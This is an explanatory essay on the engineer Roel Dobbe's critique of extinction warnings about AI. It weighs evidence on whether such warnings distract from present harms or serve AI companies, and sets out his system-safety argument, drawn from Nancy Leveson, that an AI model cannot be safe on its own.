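# Roel Dobbe's critique of the focus on existential risk in AI safety

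## Who is Roel Dobbe, and how did he come to oppose the extinction warnings?

Roel Dobbe is an engineer at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands who studies what happens when public agencies, hospitals and electricity grids come to depend on artificial intelligence. In 2023 many well-known AI researchers and company heads warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and Dobbe publicly opposed them. He argued that such warnings draw attention away from harm that AI systems already cause, and that the people behind them misunderstand what makes a technology safe. He came to these two arguments at different times and has not always made them together.

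An existential risk, or x-risk, from AI is a risk that AI will cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. The scenarios usually involve superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Many researchers who fear superintelligence work on alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue the aims and values its makers or users intend. Dobbe starts from a larger unit, the sociotechnical system, which consists of a technology and the people, organisations and rules through which it operates. For example, a welfare office that scores applicants for fraud risk is a sociotechnical system, and the scoring program is only one part of it.

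His training explains some of this. Dobbe studied systems and control, the branch of engineering that deals with how a controller (such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a human operator) keeps a process within bounds. According to TU Delft, he earned a master's degree in the subject there in 2010 and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018. From 2018 to 2020 he was an "inaugural postdoc" at the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social consequences of AI. He then returned to Delft to join the faculty of Technology, Policy and Management.

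In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Runaway Superintelligence"), an article in the Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, van Heezik (2023) calls Dobbe a co-founder of AI Now, together with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In his own biographies, Dobbe claims only the postdoc, and he told the Dutch IT magazine Computable that he had helped to build up the institute. The AI Now Institute names Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, as a cofounder. Whether or not he co-founded AI Now, Dobbe came from the research community whose warnings he later accused others of ignoring.

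### The complaint before 2023

While at AI Now, Dobbe wrote a short workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher there. It did not appear online until January 2024, but Dobbe was already citing it as a 2020 paper two years earlier. The paper discusses an influential list of safety problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues drew up in 2016. Amodei's group defined an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected, and they sorted accidents by where in the technical design process things went wrong. Raji and Dobbe chose three problems from the list and compared them with real failures.

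One of these was the death of a woman hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. On Amodei's list this looks like a problem of "safe exploration", the harm a system can do while it is still learning. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. But everyone expected a test car to fail at times, which is why a human operator sat inside it. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the US accident investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. Nothing inside the model could have shown that people were neglecting this safeguard.

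Raji and Dobbe also objected that Amodei's group had treated side effects as things an AI system does once it is running. They argued that much of the harm comes from making the system: badly paid workers label disturbing material, developers collect millions of faces without regard for privacy, and the computing adds to climate damage. Dobbe listed nearly the same harms three years later.

In the handbook chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) wrote that research under the name "AI safety" had largely been limited to a model's objective function, data and parameters, and so could not account for how people use a system or what surrounds it. He proposed borrowing instead from system safety, the engineering discipline that finds and controls hazards across a whole system, including its people and organisations, and set out seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, one of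 its pioneers. One of his examples was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A risk classification system with limited capabilities played a part. Families lost homes, and some people took their own lives.

Both texts criticise a way of analysing accidents. The criticism applies equally to researchers who worry about unfair loan decisions and to those who worry about superintelligence, if they look only at the model. Dobbe's dispute with the second group specifically began in 2023.

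### The two warnings

The first of that year's warnings was an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who numbered 27,565 by early May, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. The letter was only partly an extinction warning, though it is often remembered as one. The signatories asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. They also asked about propaganda and jobs, and called for regulators, independent audits and liability for harm caused by AI. Their first footnote cites both Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a paper on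 the dangers of large language models that Gebru co-wrote.

The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It came out on 30 May with over 300 signatories (Fortune, 2023), including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's head was Dario Amodei, whose list of problems Raji and Dobbe had criticised. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and publicise how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The statement fits the position Dobbe attacks much better than the March letter does, because it leaves out jobs, propaganda and every other present harm, and proposes no measure.

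### Hinton, Gebru and the word "existential"

Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google brought Dobbe into the argument. Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, left at the beginning of May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. A discussion followed on LinkedIn, and in June Computable interviewed Dobbe about it.

Dobbe thought Hinton was a hypocrite. Gebru, who had studied AI ethics at Google, had warned about large language models and lost her job in 2020, and Hinton, then her colleague, had not defended her. Dobbe was more bothered that Hinton had since told CNN that the dangers she and others had described were (in translation from the Dutch) "not as existential as my concerns about superintelligence". He concluded that Hinton "was and remains wilfully blind".

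Others had made this complaint before him. Fortune (2023) reported on 3 May that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at the company, especially after Gebru's departure. Whittaker expressed just as much disappointment that week in a Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*.

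Hinton did keep quiet about Gebru's departure from Google. He gave his reasons in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), published two months after Dobbe's interview. He had had no dealings with Gebru at Google, and colleagues he trusted held conflicting views. Before Gebru left, Google had wanted its employees' names off the language-model paper. Gebru set conditions and said she would consider resigning if Google could not meet them, then wrote to colleagues accusing the company of silencing marginalised voices. She says Google fired her the next day, while Google maintains that she resigned. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, later apologised for how the company had handled her departure.

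Hinton made the CNN remark to the presenter Jake Tapper on 2 May. As Rolling Stone India quotes him, he said that Gebru's ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Fast Company's interviewer put the words "existentially serious" to Whittaker too. Dobbe's version is loose but fair in substance, though Dobbe went too far in saying that Hinton had "disqualified" the other dangers. Hinton ranked them lower, and when Rolling Stone asked whether he stood by that, he repeated the ranking and added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

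Dobbe also said that Hinton "literally" tells people not to listen to those who have long called the technology inherently dangerous, but the quoted remark does not amount to that. Korn's CNN news story on the interview, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, includes no such statement either, but it leaves out the whole exchange about Gebru, so it is only weak evidence that Hinton never said it. The charge of wilful blindness is a judgement about another man's state of mind, and a silence and a ranking are thin evidence for it.

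The more useful part of the interview is the list of dangers Dobbe thought people were neglecting. He named four:

- the "colossal" impact of AI systems and their computing infrastructure on the environment and the energy transition
- the marginalisation and misuse of minority languages in language models
- the use of AI to influence elections
- the exploitation of cheap labour, often in former colonies, to label data and train models, which leaves large numbers of underpaid workers with psychological damage

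On the last of these, Rolling Stone India reports that content moderators in Kenya described severe trauma after viewing footage of murder, rape and child abuse to help train ChatGPT to recognise it. The magazine also reports that some took home as little as $1.32 an hour.

Dobbe called these "existing existential dangers". At least some of them are not existential by the definition given earlier, since nobody thinks that the mistreatment of data workers will end the human species. Whittaker used the word in the same way as Dobbe. She found it "stunning" that anyone could deny that present harms are existential, since the people who suffer them are those with the least protection. She took Hinton's remark to mean that the harms were not existential to him.

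Hinton applied the word to humanity, while Whittaker applied it to the particular people whose lives AI damages. Dobbe never defined it in the interview, but his examples suggest a sense close to Whittaker's, extended to the planet and democracy. Separating the two senses removes some of the disagreement. Hinton can accept that data workers suffer serious harm now, and Dobbe can accept that their suffering doesn't threaten the survival of the species. They would still disagree about whether a machine takeover is likely enough to be the top priority, however the word is defined.

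In 2023, Dobbe was also concerned about human control of AI. He told Computable that ChatGPT and similar systems were becoming so complex that nobody understood how they worked or how their errors arose, and that society must arrange its vital systems so that people stay in charge of them. The threat he had in mind was dependence on the software of large technology companies, which he thought had already left public institutions such as the Dutch tax authority with less control. He also expected AI to do a lot of good, for instance in medicine if doctors kept control of it.

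### From Bletchley to Paris

Dobbe next responded to the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had quoted the extinction statement approvingly in an earlier speech, and he interviewed Elon Musk around the time of the summit. The interview alarmed Dobbe, who considered Musk's safety record at Tesla and Twitter abysmal. On 23 November he published *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an essay for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society.

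The essay is his most direct attack on the extinction scenario. He wrote that for superintelligence "only science fiction books provide any proof of existence", and he objected to the billionaires who paid for policy advisers in London and Washington, most of them adherents of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. He acknowledged that "many" had already made the point about distraction, but wrote that people less often discussed how the safety methods of AI companies "have little to do with actual safety engineering". He had made this complaint in 2020 and 2022, and now applied it to the most capable models and to the people who feared them most. He also made a new claim, that the inherent risks of more complex models have nothing to do with their "capabilities" or "intelligence".

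Van Heezik's article in De Groene followed a week later, on 30 November. In it, Dobbe said that the x-risk movement defines the risk wrongly and too narrowly, as extinction by superintelligence, and then assumes that alignment can fix it. Van Heezik also reports Dobbe's view that there is no scientific evidence for such an extinction, and a reply from Joep Meindertsma, the Dutch entrepreneur who founded the campaign group PauseAI. Meindertsma asked how much the missing evidence matters when the stakes are so high, and said it was enough for him that people can imagine the scenarios. This is one of the few direct replies to Dobbe, and it addresses his point about evidence but not the one about alignment.

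By February 2025, Dobbe had turned from the extinction warnings to the International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of 96 experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio had just published ahead of a summit in Paris. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a policy brief dated 5 February, responds to the report. It disputes the idea that safety is a technical property that engineers can add to a model, and it credits the panel with recognising that system safety is needed. Although Bengio had signed both warnings of 2023, the brief does not argue against superintelligence or the possibility of extinction, and it mentions loss of control only as one of the malfunctions on the panel's list.

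Still, much carried over. The brief opens with ecological damage, inequality and technology billionaires' meddling in elections, a list close to the one from June 2023. It also repeats the AlgoSoc essay's slogan that a "safe frontier model" is an oxymoron, with "general-purpose AI" replacing "frontier model". The tone is milder, however. Dobbe had called these models "unsafe-by-design" in 2023, but when he asked in 2025 whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answered, "In some ways, yes."

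Nothing in the brief suggests that he had changed his mind about superintelligence. A likelier explanation is that the panel he was answering had covered bias, privacy, labour markets and the environment alongside loss of control, so it would have been hard to accuse its members of ignoring present harms. The brief does not depend on the 2023 claims, so someone who thinks extinction by AI quite likely could accept nearly all of it.

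Dobbe has since continued to work on the engineering side. A bibliography page, *Roel Dobbe*, lists a June 2025 paper on the "sociotechnical limits" of aligning models through human feedback, the technique AI companies use to make chatbots helpful and inoffensive. PublicSpaces, a Dutch organisation of which he is a board member, lists him for its 2026 conference as a researcher on safety, sustainability and justice.

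## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms and serve AI companies?

Dobbe told van Heezik that the story about existential risk diverts attention from risks that already exist. He also said that the dangers of superintelligence give technology companies a convenient way to shift attention to the future and so avoid regulation. The first claim is about how the warnings affect other people's attention and the second is about who benefits from them, so either could be true without the other. A scientist with no stake in any company could sincerely warn of extinction and still crowd out discussion of biased welfare software, while a company could promote the warnings for selfish reasons without making anyone care less about bias.

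### The distraction argument in steps

Dobbe never set out the claim about attention formally. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, did so for the version they found in newspapers and blogs. They were reconstructing a common line of thought, not answering Dobbe. Their version has two premises:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim legislation at future AI.
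2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion is that discussion of existential risk distracts from real, present harm.

Premise 1 is empirical. It fails if the four things are not happening, or if something else causes them. Swoboda and colleagues think it fails in both ways. For example, they attribute the investment boom to ChatGPT, and the prominence of executives to the power and money they already had. Premise 2 also depends on an empirical assumption, that attention and resources for AI's problems come from a fixed pool. If the pool can grow, a parliament can take up both superintelligence and biased software.

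Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. Removing prejudice from training data, for instance, may help people now but do little to prevent a machine takeover. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and this is a reason to check their examples carefully. They point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. American politicians had therefore not dropped present harms, but we can't tell from these examples what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

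Dobbe's argument depends on only one part of premise 1, the assumption that concern about extinction takes up attention that would otherwise go to present harms.

### What frightening headlines do to public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this assumption on the public in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments had 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Except for a control group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, depending on their group. In February, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In May, they rated how likely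 each outcome was and how much impact it would have, and in June they rated all three.

The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating. "Not significant" means the result could easily be due to chance after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses. A dash means the article gives no such result.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
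| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, and in February they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harm. Only the May result for impact suggested distraction, and the larger June study did not replicate it. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

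This is good evidence that a reader who hears about extinction doesn't stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about whether these concerns compete for limited attention and money, because participants can rate both dangers highly, whereas a minister with one bill to draft or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the study better. It counts the result against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on political agendas,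 funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Dobbe's examples in 2023 mostly concerned such institutional effects.

### Careers, budgets and laws

Dobbe thought existential risk got so much attention mainly because of opportunism. He said millions were going into think tanks on the subject, and prizes and scholarships were luring students at top universities into it. Van Heezik supports this with a Washington Post investigation, which found that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, had set aside almost half a billion dollars to recruit talent. Students could get fellowships worth $80,000 a year.

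If money on this scale redirects careers, it should also affect what researchers publish. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share on AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on AI ethics, the field that studies discrimination, privacy and similar harms. The ethics share stayed between 5% and 7%, though the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences grew so fast. At the mainstream technical conferences, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2%.

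Silva is a severe critic of AI safety, and these figures are the best support for Dobbe's side of the argument about research, but they don't show that safety took anything from ethics. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and nobody knows whether it would have grown faster if safety research had been less popular. Most of the new safety work is also not about extinction. Almost three quarters of it is interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Companies that sell chatbots want much of this work done anyway. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about keeping control of AI, scheming by models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, also found that the field covers much more than existential risk.

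Students' choice between the two fields does matter, though. Silva found that 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 11% of safety papers. The fields also have little contact. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that 83% of co-authorship collaborations are within one field. That pattern could come from rivalry over the same grants or from separate funding sources, and co-authorship data can't show which.

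The definition of safety may do more harm than competition for students. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, says that if people define safety as the prevention of catastrophe, projects on lesser or present harms automatically get lower priority, and politicians deliberating about safety stop consulting the experts on those harms. This can happen without anyone intending it. Something similar appears in the frameworks in which AI companies say what would make them hold a model back. According to Silva, these concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no trigger for discrimination. Silva names Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks as exceptions. This is an institutional effect of the kind Dobbe feared, although it concerns what companies watch for, not what the law requires of them.

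There is little evidence on budgets. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites a comparison of several indicators from before and after the two warnings of 2023, which suggests that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of that year. He adds that too much else was happening to be sure of the cause.

### Is it a distraction if the danger is real?

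Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, was replying to AI ethicists in general, not to Dobbe. He imagines two neighbouring fields that share one pool of attention. If the pool is fixed, whatever one field gains, the other loses. But a scare about one field may also convince people that the whole area matters, and the pool may then grow enough for both to gain. Häggström thinks only evidence can settle which of these happens, and that the critics have been too certain.

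He also thinks it matters more whether the existential risk is real. If it isn't, money spent on it is wasted even when no other field suffers. If it is, taking some money from other problems may be justified. Calling extinction risk a distraction assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets, so the argument can't be used to prove that. Dobbe did offer a separate reason, his view that only science fiction supports the scenarios, and the case against existential risk depends much more on that reason than on any measurement of attention.

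In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) responds to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that threatens the species. Anyone who wants to set the danger aside therefore has to be extremely sure it won't happen. He also asks why people should not care about both present harms and extinction, since the same regulators will have to deal with both and today's decisions limit later ones.

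Price's principle is a good answer to anyone who dismisses extinction as speculative, but it doesn't determine how much money the danger should get, or at whose expense. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that the risks could be extreme but argues that more urgent harms should be dealt with first because research resources are limited. Hoes and Gilardi's findings are all compatible with that position.

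### The Dutch petition of June 2023

Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI gave the most direct reply to Dobbe's complaint that extinction warnings distract from present harms. He told van Heezik that people who worry about x-risk are also alert to other dangers. His own greatest near-term fear, for example, was that criminals would use AI to hack the systems on which food supplies and communications depend.

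He could also point to a petition that Meindertsma and others published in June 2023, *Politiek, neem controle over AI* ("Politicians, take control of AI"), which many prominent Dutch people signed. Meindertsma's early version gave existential risk more room, but he realised that fewer people would sign it, so the organisers moved the emphasis to existing risks such as prejudice, disinformation and threats to privacy. The text still mentioned existential risk, and two Dutch organisations that work on technology and rights, Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom, refused to sign. Van Heezik attributes their refusal to how "allergic" such organisations were to the idea.

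The petition is a small counterexample to the distraction argument, because a man who feared extinction helped produce a public appeal that was mostly about present harms. But he changed the emphasis for tactical reasons, so it doesn't prove that he ranked those harms highly. The refusal also had a downside, because an appeal about prejudice and privacy went out without two organisations that had long campaigned on such subjects. The disagreement was about something else in the text.

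Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public, and that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, it makes tactical sense for campaigners against extinction to talk about present harms.

### Who benefits from the warnings?

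Dobbe's claim about company interests was partly about governments. By "safety washing" he meant acting as though one cares a great deal about safety while leaving innovation and commerce entirely free. His example was Rishi Sunak at the Bletchley summit, who had warned of extinction, promised a research institute and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Sunak's technology minister, Michelle Donelan, then cited the European headquarters that Anthropic and OpenAI had opened in Britain as a sign that the approach was working. Trade unions and human rights groups complained that the organisers had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Dobbe wanted independent teams from many disciplines to study all kinds of risk, rather than leaving the work to computer scientists close to the companies.

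The charge fits Bletchley fairly well. Sunak's government did combine grave warnings with light rules, and it was open about wanting the companies' business. But how the government used the warnings is not evidence of whether they are true. If a man who sells smoke alarms tells you that your wiring is dangerous, his interest is a reason to get a second opinion, but it doesn't make the wiring any safer. Price makes a similar point about whistleblowers. Their opponents often attack their character, and Price wants decision-makers to disregard such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

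When a company's own executives are the only source for a claim, their interests should lower our confidence in it. But Swoboda and colleagues note that academics and others who did not share the executives' interests also signed the extinction statement. Van Heezik points out that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who both fund existential-risk organisations, were early backers of Anthropic and could profit if customers come to value safety. Yet he doesn't think this amounts to a conspiracy, since the billionaires compete with one another.

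A more testable version of Dobbe's claim is that talk of extinction helps companies put off regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers who decided in 1953 to answer damaging research by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies achieve the same end by flooding the debate with possible future risks. Swoboda and colleagues also use the example of tobacco, but they argue that industries facing regulation have typically played down their dangers, and that a company that frightens politicians risks more regulation.

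OpenAI's lobbying in 2023 doesn't settle whether extinction warnings serve AI companies. In his AlgoSoc essay, Dobbe accused OpenAI of asking politicians for regulation in public while quietly lobbying against it. Van Heezik, relying on an investigation by Time, reports that the company successfully lobbied the EU to keep ChatGPT out of the AI Act's "high risk" class, which carries the strictest rules. His account supports the charge of hypocrisy, but nothing in it suggests that OpenAI used the risk of extinction as an argument when lobbying the EU.

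The crisis on OpenAI's board that November complicates the strongest form of the claim. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on the 17th, but he returned within days after pressure from Microsoft and a protest letter from employees. Meindertsma took this as proof that there was no conspiracy in the industry, only a struggle between people who wanted to make money and scientists who worried about the risks. Dobbe's reading was surprisingly similar. He thought little of the safety ideas of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who opposed Altman, but it seemed to him that Sutskever and the effective altruists on the board had resisted Altman's course and wanted to commercialise less hastily. On that reading, at least some people who feared extinction were an obstacle to the company's business. But they lost, which is consistent with Dobbe's view that such concern does not hinder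 commerce.

### The companies ask for a slowdown

The companies' position changed in September 2026. *Ai-sector stemt in met pauze om catastrofe te voorkomen* (Monterie, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on all leading developers to slow down for about two years so that alignment and other safety work could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI, expressed support. A company that wanted only to postpone regulation would be unlikely to ask for this. Critics can reply that a joint slowdown would protect the leaders from newcomers and that expressing support is not binding. Both points are fair, but the claim that the companies are acting selfishly is hard to test if both resisting limits and requesting them count as evidence for it.

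AI companies that keep building may still sincerely believe their extinction warnings. TheWrap quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it but feel locked in a race because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. If he is right, a company can be dangerous even if it believes its own warnings.

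The laws AI companies seek are better evidence of their interests than their public statements. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. The episode supports Dobbe's suspicion that a company can warn loudly of catastrophe and still prefer light regulation. But the bill's critics were safety advocates, so in this case concern about catastrophic AI worked against the company's interests.

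### The dispute returns to the Netherlands

Bits of Freedom, which had refused to sign the 2023 petition, answered Amodei within days. Its *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026) ("Now that the AI monster is turning on its maker") argues that AI already kills people, in Gaza and in American strikes on Iran, but that what alarms company bosses is the possibility of it killing everyone, themselves included. It also complains that the EU has postponed full application of its AI Act from the summer of 2026 to August 2028, partly because of lobbying by American technology companies. This is a clear case of companies delaying rules on present harms, but Bits of Freedom blames the delay on lobbying, not fear of extinction, and says that lawmakers shaped the Act with Europe's place in the AI race in mind. It also reports that Presidents Trump and Xi both dismissed the bosses' warnings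 as scaremongering, so the warnings had not persuaded the two governments that matter most.

The same month, the Dutch magazine Vrij Nederland published a letter from eleven academics, writers and technologists. They were angry about a talk show on which the technology commentator Alexander Klöpping had discussed the chance that AI would exterminate humanity. They objected that nobody had given any basis for the 10% estimate they believed he had in mind, and that frightening images of human-like machines draw attention away from the important questions. Their complaint closely resembles the one Dobbe made in 2023. He did not sign the letter, though one of the signatories, Cynthia Liem, also works at TU Delft.

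The assumption of a fixed pool of attention is most plausible for television, because a talk show has limited time and Klöpping was using it. But the letter contains no evidence on whether the producers would otherwise have given that time to underpaid data workers or the victims of a faulty fraud score.

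## Why does Dobbe say that an AI model cannot be safe by itself?

Dobbe argues that safety belongs to a whole system and that an AI model is only one part of it, so nobody can make a model safe without knowing how people will use it. This engineering argument does not depend on anyone's motives or on how much attention people pay to extinction. He takes the idea from Nancy Leveson, a system safety pioneer and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Safety-III*, Leveson credits the systems approach with significantly reducing accident rates, particularly in aviation, though her assessment is not independent because she helped develop the approach.

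### Hazards and the whole system

Leveson focuses on hazards, while many engineers focus on failures. A hazard is a system state that leads to loss under worst-case conditions. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized and 193 people died. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its doors open and arrived without incident. By Leveson's definition, the open doors were a hazard on both trips, and the Herald was unlucky in its speed and the depth of the water. Designers can't control the depth of the water, but they could have given the Herald a wheelhouse light to show whether the doors were closed.

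Safety also depends on how the parts of a system fit together. Nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve, and Leveson considers it meaningless to talk about the safety of a valve without knowing where it is used. She also gives the example of a gun, which may endanger nobody when fired in an empty desert but is far from safe in a crowded shopping mall, even though it is equally reliable in both places.

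Dobbe treats an AI model as Leveson treats the valve. In his 2022 handbook chapter he drew the boundary of the system around the model, its operators, the people it affects and the institutions that govern it, and applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI:

1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.
2. A chain of events is too narrow to explain an accident, which involves the whole sociotechnical system.
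3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk. Training can make a model's errors rarer but can't rule them out, so designers need safeguards for when it fails.
4. Operators make errors because of the conditions they work in, so designers should change those conditions.
5. Software can do exactly what its specification requires and still be unsafe.
6. Systems drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, and managers can detect and prevent the drift.
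7. Blame gets in the way of understanding how the system as a whole contributed to a loss.

A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 shows how this changes an investigation. A Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck that was crossing the highway. Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. US accident investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers. They also found that Tesla's design let people stop paying attention for long periods and that its system could not identify a truck crossing the car's path, problems that a warning to drivers would not have fixed.

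### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Reliability is the probability that a part will do what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Leveson's clearest example of an unsafe system with reliable parts is the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs unfolded during descent and produced stray signals, which was normal. Engineers had told the programmers that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software switched off the descent engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

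Dobbe's own example is facial recognition. His 2025 policy brief points out that people with malicious intent can use an accurate system to marginalise a group very reliably. This shows that accuracy is not enough, but the example fits Leveson's theory less well than the lander does. She defines an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss, and a government that uses cameras to persecute a minority has planned the loss. Better hazard analysis by that government would not help the victims. They need laws and institutions to restrain it, and Dobbe would count those as part of the system.

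Dobbe uses AI weather forecasts in aviation to show that reliability is not necessary for safety either. A wrong forecast may be costly, but flying can still be safe because crews can correct the forecast with real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

That example works because the error shows up in time for someone competent to respond. If the instruments and the pilots were as unreliable as the forecast, the flight would not be safe. Reliability still matters, because an unreliable part is acceptable only where other parts make up for it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws on both Leveson and Dobbe, makes the more cautious claim that good results on tests of a model's accuracy, fairness or alignment are necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety.

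### The childcare benefits scandal

Leveson lists four conditions that anyone or anything must meet to control a process:

- Goal: the controller has objectives, including limits that it must not break.
- Action: the controller can affect the process.
- Observability: the controller can find out what state the process is in.
- Model: the controller has a picture of how the process works and how it will respond.

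A thermostat has a target temperature, a switch for the boiler, a thermometer and a built-in rule that heating makes a room warmer. Leveson calls the last of these the process model, though Dobbe uses that name for all four together. Leveson says many accidents happen because the controller's model does not match reality. The ferry's captain, for instance, thought the doors were shut when they were open.

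Dobbe applied the four conditions to the false fraud accusations of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The software involved was the tax authority's risk classification system, and the Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that it had played a part in the scandal. In the same passage, Dobbe discusses System Risk Indication (SyRI), a separate legal instrument for detecting benefit and tax fraud through risk profiles. Earlier in 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

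Dobbe argues that the risk classification system met only the action condition, since it informed decisions about families. It failed the observability condition because it relied on illegitimate inputs, and he says that the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. It had no model of how a false accusation affects a family. Many families ran up large debts, and some marriages broke up. The system also failed the goal condition because nothing in it ruled out condemning people without justification. Dobbe argues that if the designers had included the effects of a wrong classification on a family's money and health, they would have seen the need for safeguards, which under Dutch law would have included a proper way to contest the verdict.

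Dobbe says AI systems played a "central role" in the harm, but his analysis supports a weaker claim, because most of the missing safeguards were legal and administrative. Officials using a paper checklist could have done much the same damage if they had the same powers and no duty to hear the family. This is a good argument for looking at the whole system, but it also makes the scandal a less clear example of harm by AI.

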